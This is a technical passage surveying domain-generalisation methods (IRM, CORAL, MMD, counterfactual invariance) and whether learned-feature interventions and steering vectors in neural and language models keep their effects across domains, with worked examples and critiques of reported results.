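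Li and colleagues' proof generalises this calculation. Finding the weights means solving one linear equation per training domain, with one unknown per nuisance factor. A solution exists whenever there are at least as many factors as domains and the domains' mean vectors are linearly independent. Benchmark datasets often have fewer than five training domains, and images have a great many nuisance factors.

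Li and colleagues try to remove the redundant artefact by penalising the amount of information that the representation retains about the input. Vuong and colleagues object that compression may discard the causal feature instead, because simple clues such as texture and background take less information to represent. In their test on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, raising the weight of the compression penalty from 1 to 100 cut accuracy on unseen sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. The clinic example, where the artefact is a single number, supports their objection. If a sign of real disease had mean Y and variance 1, it would classify only 84% of patients correctly, so a network that could keep only one number would do better in training by keeping the artefact.

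### Too few domains

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) determines how many training domains IRM needs in a model like the one above. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the mean and variance of the others, the nuisance features, depend on the domain. The observed input is a linear mixture of both. Let E be the number of training domains and d_e the number of nuisance features.

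If E > d_e, then, except in degenerate cases, every linear representation that meets IRM's constraint and has a non-trivial head uses only the invariant features. If E ≤ d_e and the domains' mean vectors are linearly independent, some representation that uses nuisance features meets the constraint and has a lower training error than the best predictor based on invariant features alone. IRM's optimum then relies on nuisance features even with unlimited data from each domain. In the clinic example, the first two clinics already determine the weights, so adding a third training clinic with the new clinic's habits would leave no solution.

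More domains help less when the input is a non-linear mixture of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that outputs only the invariant features for inputs near the training domains, and all the features elsewhere. The share of training inputs that fall elsewhere shrinks exponentially with the number of nuisance features. With 100 nuisance features and a suitable definition of "near", this share is about four in a million, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. In a new domain far enough from all the training domains, the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training on nearly every input. If the nuisance correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem shows that a nearly perfect score on the training domains cannot rule out such an encoder, but it does not show that gradient descent would find one.

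### When the penalty enforces a weaker condition

The number of domains is not always the problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* studies the practical version of IRM, which replaces the requirement that no other head do better in any domain with an easier one: rescaling the prediction must not reduce the loss in any domain. For squared error this amounts to one equation per domain,

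E[(Ŷ − Y) · Ŷ] = 0

The paper's example has two input bits and a label, each equal to 1 or −1. The shape bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour bit disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. The table shows the prediction when the shape bit is 1, along with the average loss, where the loss is half the squared error.

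| | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, colour bit 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction, colour bit −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Change when the colour flips | 0.49 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Loss in the training domains | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.15 and 0.17 |
| Loss in the test domain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Flipping the colour bit while holding the shape bit fixed is an intervention on a nuisance factor. The practical penalty is meant to remove the influence of colour, but it makes the prediction more sensitive to this intervention than ordinary training does. Adding any number of training domains in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time leaves the predictor unchanged. The harm was smaller with neural networks and coloured digit images. In the main experiment, practical IRM did about as badly on the test domain as ordinary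 training.

The paper also examines when full IRM's invariances extend from the training domains to a whole family of domains. If the probabilities vary continuously with a parameter θ between 0 and 1, even training on every domain with θ below 1/4 may not be enough, because the relationship can change beyond that point. If the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, and inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two domains suffice. For infinitely many input values, the paper's guarantee requires a continuous range of training domains. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result, for continuous features, that two domains can be too few.

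### Stronger penalties and more domains

A strong penalty can also remove information that invariance would have allowed the network to keep. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, ran a synthetic test in which Y and D are independent fair coin flips and the network observes three quantities:

G₁ = Y + noise
G₂ = 2Y + 2D + noise
G₃ = D + noise

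where each noise term is an independent normal variable with variance 1. They trained an encoder with an MMD penalty, then fitted one linear classifier to predict D from its output and another to predict Y. At the highest penalty weight, accuracy on D was 50%, which is chance, but accuracy on Y was only 54.2%.

Chevalley and colleagues attribute the loss to a strong correlation between Y and D, but their equations make the two independent. G₁ does not depend on D and alone predicts Y correctly 69% of the time. The combination G₁ + 0.4G₂ − 0.8G₃ cancels D exactly and raises accuracy to 75%. The encoder could therefore have been perfectly invariant and much more accurate, but training discarded useful information. It had moved the encoder towards the degenerate solution that Sun and Saenko warned about, in which every input receives the same features. The test set had only 200 examples, so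 the 54.2% figure is uncertain, but a gap of 20 points is hard to attribute to sampling.

A better head can't repair this kind of loss. Under assumptions that include a causal factor with a stable relation to the label, Vuong and colleagues prove that a head optimal in every domain exists if and only if the encoder retains all the input's information about the invariant features. An alignment penalty rewards the encoder for discarding whatever differs between domains, but doesn't ensure that it keeps the information about the invariant features.

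Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that adding domains makes the problem worse. Each new domain creates more pairs whose class-conditional distributions must match, so fewer encoders satisfy all the constraints. They prove that adding domains can reduce but not increase the information about the label in the best fully invariant representation.

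This seems to contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues, in whose model adding domains solves the problem. The results differ because that model assumes the useful features are stable in every domain, so an extra domain eliminates only artefacts. Nguyen and colleagues consider features that are useful in only some domains, and a constraint across all domains eliminates those features along with the artefacts.

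Their experiment used digit images with varied rotations and colours. They held the total number of training images fixed while dividing it among more and more domains, and trained with CORAL at several penalty weights. Accuracy on the target domain first rose and then fell as the number of domains grew:

| CORAL penalty weight | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the most domains (%) | Drop (points) |
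|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.96 | 69.38 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 71.64 | 68.77 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 70.10 | 66.46 | 3.64 |
| 250 | 68.75 | 63.67 | 5.08 |
| 500 | 67.69 | 59.78 | 7.91 |

The drop grows with the penalty weight, which suggests that alignment is at least partly responsible. But the total number of images is fixed, so adding domains leaves fewer images in each and makes the covariance estimates that CORAL compares noisier. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

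Nguyen and colleagues propose to align only some domains. Their network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes for a given image. Each expert aligns a class across two domains mainly when the router sends it images of that class from both. On PACS, the same architecture reached 89.1% with no alignment, 87.1% when it aligned all domains, and 90.9% with the full method, which combines selective alignment with extra terms that regulate the router. Without those terms, selective alignment reached 89.0%, which is better than aligning all domains but no better than no alignment.

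## What happens when a learned feature is set to a chosen value?

An encoder maps many different inputs to the same feature value, however well training has matched its features. Setting Z to that value in the world is therefore ambiguous, because the value doesn't determine which input, or which state of the patient behind it, should result. Setting Z inside the network is unambiguous, because the experimenter just overwrites some numbers. Matched features provide a good deal of information about edits inside the network but very little about changes in the world.

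### One cholesterol level, two risks

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. LDL and HDL are each either low or high, and people with one low and the other high have medium total cholesterol.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | P(heart disease) |
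|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Among people whose total cholesterol happens to be medium, 61% have heart disease. A drug that gave everybody a medium total through high HDL and low LDL would produce a rate of 10%, while one that did so through low HDL and high LDL would produce a rate of 80%. The rate in the whole population is 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium can either lower or raise the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They add that a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because a trial of one drug would show only that drug's effect.

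Now suppose that two hospitals have this same population and these same risks, but stock different drugs. All observed distributions and causal mechanisms are the same in both, yet P(Y = 1 | do(Z = medium)) is 0.1 in one hospital and 0.8 in the other. The hospitals differ only in how they carry out the intervention, whereas Example A needed two different mechanisms to produce such a gap. Interventional invariance is therefore undefined for total cholesterol until somebody specifies how to change the cholesterol level.

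Whether setting a feature has an ambiguous effect depends on the label. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends on the total alone, with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for a low, medium and high total, so setting the total to medium gives a risk of 0.3 by either route. The example also contains a disease that depends on HDL alone, and setting the total to medium gives a risk of 0.2 or 0.9 for that disease, depending on the route.

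Observational data can give some warning. In the first version, the HDL-related disease helps predict heart disease even among people with the same medium total, because it is a sign of high HDL. It does not help in the second version, which also violates faithfulness because nothing in the graph explains why two different combinations of HDL and LDL would carry the same risk. Spirtes and Scheines therefore relax the faithfulness assumption to allow for summaries of this kind.

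### Which images count as the same?

A learned feature of an image summarises thousands of pixels instead of two lipids. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, work out when such a summary has a definite effect. They consider a behaviour T that follows an image, such as a person's answer to a question about it. In their main example, two hidden coin flips determine the image. H₁ adds a vertical bar and H₂ adds a horizontal one. T depends on the horizontal bar and directly on H₁, so a vertical bar predicts T, but drawing one into the image would not change T.

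The effect of showing a particular image i, whatever the coins were, is

P(T = 1 | man(I = i)) = Σ_h P(T = 1 | i, h) · P(h)

where "man" stands for manipulating the pixels and nothing else. Images with the same effect form a causal class. Suppose now that somebody sets a feature Z to z by picking an image i with h(i) = z, with probability q(i). The result is

Σ_i q(i) · P(T = 1 | man(I = i))

This is the same for every choice of q exactly when all the images with feature value z belong to one causal class.

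To see how this can fail, let the probability that T = 1 be 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.4 if H₁ is on. Among natural images, T = 1 half the time both for those with only a vertical bar and for those with only a horizontal bar. An encoder trained only to predict T can therefore give both kinds of image the same feature value, since distinguishing them would not improve its predictions. Showing everybody either kind of image would then set the feature to the same value, but the probability that T = 1 would be 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 with a horizontal bar alone and 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 with a vertical bar alone.

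The causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues implies that such ties are rare. When images are grouped by their exact value of P(T | I), the images in each group also have the same effect in almost all distributions with that grouping. Raising the horizontal bar's contribution from 0.4 to 0.41 separates the two kinds of image above. The theorem is only modest reassurance for a learned feature, because a network trained on finite data may treat 0.50 and 0.51 as equal, and feature matching can group inputs without regard to P(Y | X), as when the fold merged inputs that had opposite labels.

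Chalupka and colleagues also trained a network to change such images as little as possible while switching the behaviour on or off. Almost 40% of its first changes failed. After twenty rounds of testing the altered images and retraining on the results, about 6% failed. Even with labels that reflected causal classes, natural images alone had not been enough to learn what many altered images would do. A later paper by the same researchers, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), extends the approach to problems where the effect is also a summary of many small measurements.

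The theory assumes that T comes after the image. That is true of labels in most image benchmarks. If somebody redraws a 9 as a 7, for example, annotators will call it a 7. For retinopathy, it depends on whether Y records the disease itself or a grader's diagnosis, which an edited photograph could change.

A claim of interventional invariance can be tested only if the team says beforehand which actions it means by interventions on the feature, such as a specific drug or a specific change to the photograph. Suppose instead that an action counts as an intervention only if it has the effects the causal model predicts for do(Z = z). *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that this definition is circular, because it makes every causal model that fits the observed distribution automatically right about interventions.

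### Renaming the coordinates

An edit inside the network avoids this ambiguity if it overwrites all of Z. Overwriting a single coordinate raises another problem, because nothing determines the choice of coordinates. Cheng and Li point out that for any smooth, invertible map φ, the encoder φ ∘ h with the head g ∘ φ⁻¹ makes the same predictions as h with g.

Suppose Z₁ measures lesions, Z₂ measures brightness, and the head outputs Z₁. An equivalent network could use W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and W₂ = Z₂, with a head that outputs W₁ − W₂. For a photograph with Z = (1, 3), W = (4, 3), and both networks output 1. Setting the second coordinate to 0 leaves the first network's output at 1 but changes the second's to 4. In terms of the original features, the edit to the second network changes (1, 3) to (4, 0), so it alters the lesion feature as well as brightness. An experimenter would conclude that the second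 coordinate is irrelevant in one network and important in the other, although the unedited networks give the same output for every input.

Matching distributions across domains does not help to choose between a feature Z and a relabelled version φ(Z). If Z has the same distribution in every domain, so does φ(Z). Likewise, if P(Z | Y) or P(Y | Z) is the same in every domain, it remains so when φ(Z) replaces Z. CORAL is designed to make covariances equal across domains. All linear relabellings preserve this equality, but some non-linear ones do not.

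Cheng and Li also worry that a single network might arrange the underlying factors differently in each domain, so that coordinate k stands for lesions in one clinic and for blur in another. To address this in their experiments on digits, they train the encoder together with a generator that turns features back into images. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt image and any change in a feature vector after it passes through the generator and back through the encoder. These penalties still do not determine which factor each coordinate represents. If the encoder rotates its output and the generator undoes the rotation, the rebuilt images are identical. The second penalty also stays the same if training draws its feature vectors from a standard normal distribution, because rotation does not change that distribution. Recovering the true factors from data requires further assumptions.

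### What matching guarantees about edits

Once the experimenter has chosen coordinates, matched features do give a guarantee. An edit is a rule e that turns Z, and perhaps a random replacement R, into a new feature vector. Use the same rule, the same head and the same distribution of R in two domains, and draw R independently of the input. If P(Z) is the same in both domains, then for every possible prediction ŷ

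P(g(e(Z, R)) = ŷ | D = d) = P(g(e(Z, R)) = ŷ | D = d′)

because both sides apply one function to variables with one distribution. The same argument covers the pair formed by the original prediction and the edited one, so the edit also flips the same share of predictions in each domain.

If the two domains match only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate. For equal numbers of examples from each domain, let ε be the error rate of the best possible domain classifier. The probability of any event that depends only on Z and R then differs between the domains by at most 1 − 2ε. If that classifier is wrong 45% of the time, an edit that flips 30% of predictions in one clinic can flip at most 40% in the other. A weak classifier's 45% error rate does not establish this bound, because a better classifier might distinguish the domains more accurately.

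The guarantee is that two matched domains will respond the same way to an edit, but that shared response can be misleading. Overwriting one coordinate often creates a combination of features that no real input produces and that the head was not trained to handle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across a wide range of editing methods. Such combinations can be harmless, but they can also activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs, so that the edit appears to confirm a wrong account of how the network works.

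The guarantee also does not extend from Ŷ to Y. In Example A, editing the sleeping-pill feature changes the predictions equally in both hospitals, but the pills harm patients in only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that a method can provably recover a unique set of features without showing that the network computes with them. Editing a feature can test whether the network computes with it.

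### Where the guarantee stops

CORAL compares only means and covariances, which is not enough to ensure that setting a feature to a chosen value has the same effect in both domains. Let Z₂, Z₃ and Z₄ each be 0 or 1. Domain 1 contains only the four triples with an even number of ones, all equally common, and domain 2 contains only the four with an odd number, also equally common. Within each domain, any two of these features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all their means and covariances match across domains. Let Z₁ be 1 for a random 1% of inputs in both domains and 0 otherwise, and let the head output Z₁ times the parity of the triple, which is 0 for an even number of ones and 1 for an odd number.

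Before any edit, the prediction is never 1 in domain 1 and is 1 for 1% of inputs in domain 2. After the experimenter sets Z₁ to 1, the prediction is 0 for every input in domain 1 and 1 for every input in domain 2. CORAL's penalty is exactly zero throughout. MMD with a Gaussian kernel does detect a difference between the domains, but the measured difference depends on the kernel's width. The squared distance is about 0.03 for σ = 1 and about 0.00008 for σ = 3, which is small enough that it could easily have little effect on training.

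Class-conditional matching guarantees that an edit has the same effect in every clinic on eyes of the same class, whether diseased or healthy. Label shift can still make the overall effect differ between clinics. In the first section's example, 10% of patients in Clinic A and 30% in Clinic B have the disease, and the lesion detector is equally reliable in both. Suppose the prediction equals the detector's output, and that output is set to 1 for everybody. In each clinic, the edit flips 10% of predictions for diseased eyes and 90% for healthy ones, but it flips 82% of all predictions in Clinic A and 66% in Clinic B. Accuracy after the edit is 10% in Clinic A and 30% in Clinic B.

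Marginal matching has the opposite weakness, because it fixes the distribution of edited predictions but not how many are correct. In the fold, the source and target error rates add up to 1 for every head. An edit followed by a head is itself a head, so the sum is still 1 after any edit.

The proof also assumes that Z is the head's only input. Many networks have connections that bypass a layer. If brightness reaches the head through one of these, and the head multiplies it by Z, then setting Z to 1 makes the prediction depend on brightness. The intervention will then have different effects at a clinic that leaves the light on for 80% of photographs and one that does so for 20%, even if P(Z) is identical. Matching would have to cover every input to the later layers.

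An experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026) shows that sharing the head matters just as much. It compares a base version of the language model OLMo 2 with a fine-tuned version, on a task whose instructions name two alternatives, human or AI. For a set of textbook summaries, the base version scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned version −0.50. Swapping the activations at the positions of the text between the two versions, at 12 different layers, left the base version's score between −0.17 and −0.05 and the fine-tuned version's between −0.61 and −0.44. But swapping the activations at all positions at layer 6 moved the base version's score to −0.48. The difference lay in the other positions and in how later layers used them. A hospital that fine-tunes its own copy of a network could get different responses to an edit even if the features at one layer still match.

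Finally, the proof covers only clinics whose features have been matched. However, a team could check a new clinic using only photographs without diagnoses, because the guarantee about Ŷ involves only the distribution of Z.

### Cheng and Li's segment scores

Cheng and Li use edits to decide which features to keep. They apply two edits to each segment of the representation. One is the edit from the first section, which overwrites segment k with a value from the pooled training domains. The other keeps segment k and overwrites everything else. For each domain this gives two scores:

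necessity: NC = P(Ŷ = Y after overwriting segment k)
sufficiency: SF = P(Ŷ ≠ Y after overwriting everything except segment k)

A segment matters if predictions fail without it, which gives a low NC, and succeed with it alone, which gives a low SF. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a perfect classifier reads only segment 1. Overwriting segment 1 leaves half the predictions correct by chance, so its NC is 0.5. Its SF is 0 because the classifier needs no other segment. An unused segment has an NC of 1 and an SF of 0.5. Cheng and Li also define a joint score, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly at first, gets wrong after the first edit and gets right after the second. This score estimates Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

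When segments are redundant, one that perfectly predicts the label can get the same NC and SF scores as a useless one. Suppose three segments each contain a perfect copy of the label, and the classifier takes a majority vote. Overwriting any one copy doesn't change the prediction, so its NC is 1. If one copy is kept and the other two are drawn together from another example, those two determine the majority, so SF is 0.5.

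To rank segments across domains, Cheng and Li use the worst value in any training domain:

−max SF − max NC − λ · max(1 − M)

where M is the share of predictions that stay the same when segment k is overwritten. They include the last term for stability and call it optional. It works against the necessity term, because it penalises a segment for changing predictions. If the classifier makes no errors on the training domains, M equals NC. With λ = 1, the last two terms then reduce to a constant minus the spread of NC between domains, and the ranking no longer rewards necessity at all.

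After ranking the segments, the method keeps the best few and trains a new head on them. On handwritten digits, the training domains were clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast images. The test domains, with accuracy in per cent, were:

| | Rotated | Inverted | Thick | Thin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 | 38.4 | 57.9 |
| MMD | 96.5 | 34.2 | 93.7 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
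| IRM | 97.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 | 55.7 | 72.1 |
| Best three segments | 95.5 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 75.8 | 87.9 |

Cheng and Li report the last average as 87.4%, but their four accuracies average 87.9%. The inverted digits, with black and white swapped, account for 11.8 points of the 15.7-point lead over IRM and 12.8 points of the 18.7-point lead over MMD. Averaged over the other three kinds of digit, the leads would be 5.3 and 7.8 points. IRM is slightly better on rotated and thick digits, so the rest of the lead over IRM comes from thin ones.

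Each PACS experiment used two of the four styles for training and the other two for testing. Averaged over all six splits, the method reached 91.4%, compared with 83.9% for MMD, 83.5% for ordinary training and 80.6% for IRM. The largest gain over MMD, 14.7 points, came from training on cartoons and sketches. MMD did better on the split that used paintings and cartoons for training (92.6% against 91.4%), contrary to the caption's claim that the new method was best on every split.

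These are large improvements, but the results do not show how much the causal scores contributed. Keeping two, three or four segments made little difference on the digits, with averages between 86.6% and 87.9%. Cheng and Li do not report the obvious control of retraining the head on randomly chosen segments from the same encoder.

Their theoretical claim is that class-conditional matching leaves the response to an intervention unconstrained. For Y that is correct, as Example A shows. Their scores, however, measure the response of Ŷ. For a replacement R drawn from the pooled domains, the necessity score in domain d is

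NC_d = Σ_y P(Y = y | D = d) · P(g(e(Z, R)) = y | Y = y, D = d)

If class-conditional matching is exact, the second factor is the same in every domain, because the domains share both the head and the distribution of R. If the label shares are also equal across domains, the first factor is the same too. The same argument applies to SF, M and the joint score. In the digit experiment, the label shares are equal because every domain contains the same digits, transformed differently. Exact matching would therefore have given each segment the same scores in every training domain, so taking the worst domain would have made no difference.

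The scores still measure whether the classifier uses a segment, which matching does not. A segment that contains only random noise can match perfectly and be useless, but it would score low. The scores would not show that the camera flash, which nurses in all eleven clinics use for suspected disease, is spurious. If the classifier relies on the flash's reflection, overwriting the segment that encodes it breaks the predictions and keeping only that segment preserves them, so the segment would rank near the top. Cheng and Li's theorem that causal segments score higher does not cover this case because it assumes that the relation between spurious factors and the label varies across domains.

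### Do edits keep their effect on other data?

Experiments with language models test how edits behave when the inputs change, and many use steering vectors. To make a steering vector, the experimenter averages the model's activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not. The experimenter then adds this vector to the activations while the model runs. This is a fixed edit in the sense above, so its effect can vary between datasets only if the datasets produce activations with different distributions.

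Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They steered the models towards mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three. In that model, a vector built from some MMLU questions raised the rate of mentions by 26 percentage points on held-out MMLU questions. The same procedure raised the rate by only 10 points on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

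Nguyen, Cox and colleagues also applied vectors built on one question set to another. The effect depended on the set they applied a vector to and hardly at all on the set they built it from. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test set's own vector, but only 0.22 with its effect on its original set. The 0.97 is partly an artefact of measuring both effects on the same questions; with separate halves of the test set, the correlation was 0.75. The vectors therefore transfer well in the sense that a transferred vector works about as well as one built on the test set, but the same vector can have very different effects on different datasets. They caution that they chose the layer separately for each vector, which confounds comparisons between vectors. Comparing one vector's effects on different datasets avoids that problem.

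An average effect can also hide opposite effects on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) built a vector for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Steering increased the intended behaviour on average, but made the intended answer less likely for about a third of test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and was lower where the activation differences of individual examples pointed in similar directions. Perfect matching would make this share equal in two domains but would not make it small.

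Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle), yet they worked about equally well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the experimenter has found the one direction in which the network stores a behaviour. Braun's 2026 thesis on the same subject, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites earlier work in which vectors carried over poorly to changed prompts.

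More elaborate edits, which learn where in the network to intervene, can fail even on new problems of the kind they were trained on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tries to find where a model stores the carried digit in addition. It uses 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems to learn which part of the activations to swap between two problems to try to swap the carry. On 64 new pairs, the swap worked in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. The domain had not changed, so the learned edit probably fitted its training pairs rather than a general mechanism. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses a harder test, closer to domain generalisation. It learns an edit on all but one of several sentence types and then applies it to the one left out.

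Results are most stable when an intervention replaces nearly all of the features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaced the activation from which a model makes its prediction with the activation from another input, then measured how often the model gave the answer that belonged to the other input. The success rate varied by at most 0.03 across groups of receiving inputs. This replacement is close to overwriting all of Z, in which case the output should depend only on the new values, so the result gives little reason to expect the same stability when an edit leaves most of the original features in place.

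All these experiments measure the model's output, whereas *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) connects edits to the label by assumption. It splits prediction into two steps, inferring a hidden variable U from the input and then predicting the label Y from the input and U. These steps correspond to P(u | x) and P(Y = 1 | x, u), the two factors whose product gave the observed association in Examples A and B. The paper assumes that the second factor is the same in every domain, while the first may change. Under further assumptions about how a pretrained representation encodes the two steps, a linear edit can replace the first and preserve the second, which simulates an unobserved domain. Training then alternates between finding the edit that hurts the predictor most and improving the predictor against it.

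Their method reached 76% accuracy on a version of the coloured digits where the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain, while IRM, CORAL and ordinary training all fell to about 10%. The result depends on the assumption that the domains share the second step. That assumption is false in Example A, where the pills harm patients in only one of the hospitals, so no edit that preserves the second step could turn one hospital's data into the other's.

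## Which kind of matching suits which causal structure?

Assumptions about what domains share also determine which of the three observational equalities training should enforce. Wang and Veitch assume that domains share every causal mechanism and differ only in the distribution of one hidden variable. Under that assumption, a feature that doesn't respond to the nuisance factor satisfies class-conditional, marginal or sufficiency invariance, depending on the causal graph. Enforcing the wrong equality can make features depend more on the nuisance factor.

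### Domains that share every causal relation

In Wang and Veitch's account, the nuisance factor N affects the input but not the label, yet is associated with the label because a hidden variable U affects both. In the first section's example, N is the room light and U is age. A set of domains fits the definition if

P(X, Y | D = d) = Σ_n Σ_u P(X, Y, N = n | U = u) · P(U = u | D = d)

with integrals in place of sums for continuous variables. Only the last factor depends on the domain. One clinic may have older patients than another, but age must affect disease and lighting in the same way at both. Wang and Veitch call such domains "causally invariant with spurious associations".

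X⊥ is the part of the input that N does not affect, such as the visible damage to blood vessels. A feature is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is a function of X⊥. The definition also requires that U does not confound X⊥ and Y, and that no other variable in the graph causes U.

These conditions leave only three families of causal graph. Since causal graphs have no cycles, either Y affects X⊥ or X⊥ affects Y. If X⊥ affects Y, then U can influence Y directly or through X⊥, but not both ways, because it would then confound the two. Wang and Veitch prove that domains satisfy the definition if and only if their shared graph belongs to one of these families:

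- Anti-causal (U → Y → X⊥): the label causes the input. Retinopathy damages the vessels that appear in the photograph, and the room light affects the same photograph.
- Confounded outcome (U → Y ← X⊥): the input causes the label, and U also affects the label directly. Y records whether any reader judged a product review helpful, N is how upbeat the writer is, and the domains are books and electronics. Upbeat people may be readier to call a review helpful, and more of them may engage with reviews of books.
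- Confounded descendant (U → X⊥ → Y): U affects the label only through the input. A hospital predicts a disease from many medical tests, some of which measure its causes and others its effects. Patient demographics are associated with the test results, in ways that vary between hospitals. X⊥ consists of the direct causes of the disease.

In the first two families U also affects N. In the third, U or X⊥ does.

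### Why each family implies a different equality

The argument is based on the paths in the graph that connect D to X⊥ or Y. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain of arrows blocks the chain. If two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and conditioning on that variable opens it.

In the anti-causal family, the path from D to X⊥ is D → U → Y → X⊥. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, so P(X⊥ | Y) is the same in every domain. For confounded outcomes, the path is D → U → Y ← X⊥. The collider at Y blocks it, so P(X⊥) is the same in every domain. Conditioning on Y would open the path, so class-conditional matching is generally wrong for reviews. In the confounded-descendant family, the chain from D to Y passes through X⊥, so P(Y | X⊥) is the same in every domain.

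Wang and Veitch conclude that every counterfactually invariant feature Z has class-conditional invariance in the anti-causal family, marginal invariance in the confounded-outcome family, and sufficiency invariance in the confounded-descendant family. The first two conclusions follow because Z is a function of X⊥. The third also requires Z to keep the information in X⊥ that matters for the label, a condition their theorem omits. For example, a constant feature never responds to N, but P(Y | Z) then equals P(Y), which differs between hospitals whenever the causes of the disease are more common in one of them.

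### A matched feature can still respond to the nuisance factor

Counterfactual invariance implies matching, but matching does not imply counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how little can be inferred about counterfactual invariance from matching, even when N is recorded and nothing confounds it with the feature. Let the light N and the feature Z each be 0 or 1. For any eye, the feature can respond to the light in four ways: always 0, always 1, equal to N, or the opposite of N.

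Suppose Z equals N for half the eyes and the opposite of N for the other half. Then Z is 1 half the time whether the light is on or off, so Z and N are independent, but switching the light changes Z for every eye. If instead Z is always 0 for half the eyes and always 1 for the rest, the data look identical, but switching the light never changes Z. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds the share of inputs for which the feature would stay the same.

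They also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by N, which casts doubt on whether a useful X⊥ exists. If the light affects every pixel, only constant features are invariant. The exceptions have measure zero, but real cameras may be among them. If the light multiplied every pixel by the same factor, for example, the ratio of two pixels would not change. But anyone who relies on such a feature is making a substantive assumption about cameras.

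Even if we require only one equality and consider only linear representations, several of them may satisfy it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that a sufficiency-based criterion identifies the invariant subspace of features only if no other subspace of the same dimension satisfies the criterion.

### How the wrong equality adds nuisance information

In this invented example, a penalty can push an encoder towards the nuisance factor. Disease affects 10% of patients in Clinic A and 30% in Clinic B. Lesions are visible in every diseased eye and no healthy one, and X⊥ contains only the lesions. Nurses leave the light on for two in nine healthy patients in Clinic A and for none in Clinic B.

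| Z = 1 when | P(Z = 1), A and B | Errors, A and B | Responds to the light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lesion is visible | 10%, 30% | 0%, 0% | no |
| a lesion is visible or the light is on | 30%, 30% | 20%, 0% | yes |
| never | 0%, 0% | 10%, 30% | no |

The lesion detector is perfect and counterfactually invariant, but a strong marginal penalty rules it out. The constant feature has the same distribution in both clinics, but it makes twice as many total errors as the feature that also depends on the light, so training selects the light-dependent feature. Switching the light on would then change Z for every healthy eye. A class-conditional penalty would have kept the lesion detector and ruled out the light-dependent feature, which equals 1 for 22% of healthy eyes in Clinic A and none in Clinic B.

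In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove that no single independence condition is valid for all the kinds of shift they consider. They also tested different conditions on a version of small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, in which the lighting depended on the toy's category. Their penalty compared the features of toys photographed under different lighting. The correct version of the penalty compared only toys of the same category in the same domain.

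| Penalty compares toys within | Accuracy in the new domain (%) |
|---|---|
| the same category and domain | 85.4 |
| the same category | 79.7 |
| the same domain | 76.2 |
| no restriction | 72.7 |

Conditioning on the domain matters here because each domain contains different toys. Ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy, and even the incorrect penalties did better than that at a well-chosen weight. At higher weights, accuracy with an incorrect penalty fell below 40%. Kaur and colleagues chose the settings using validation data that resembled the test domain, which a team facing an unseen domain doesn't have.

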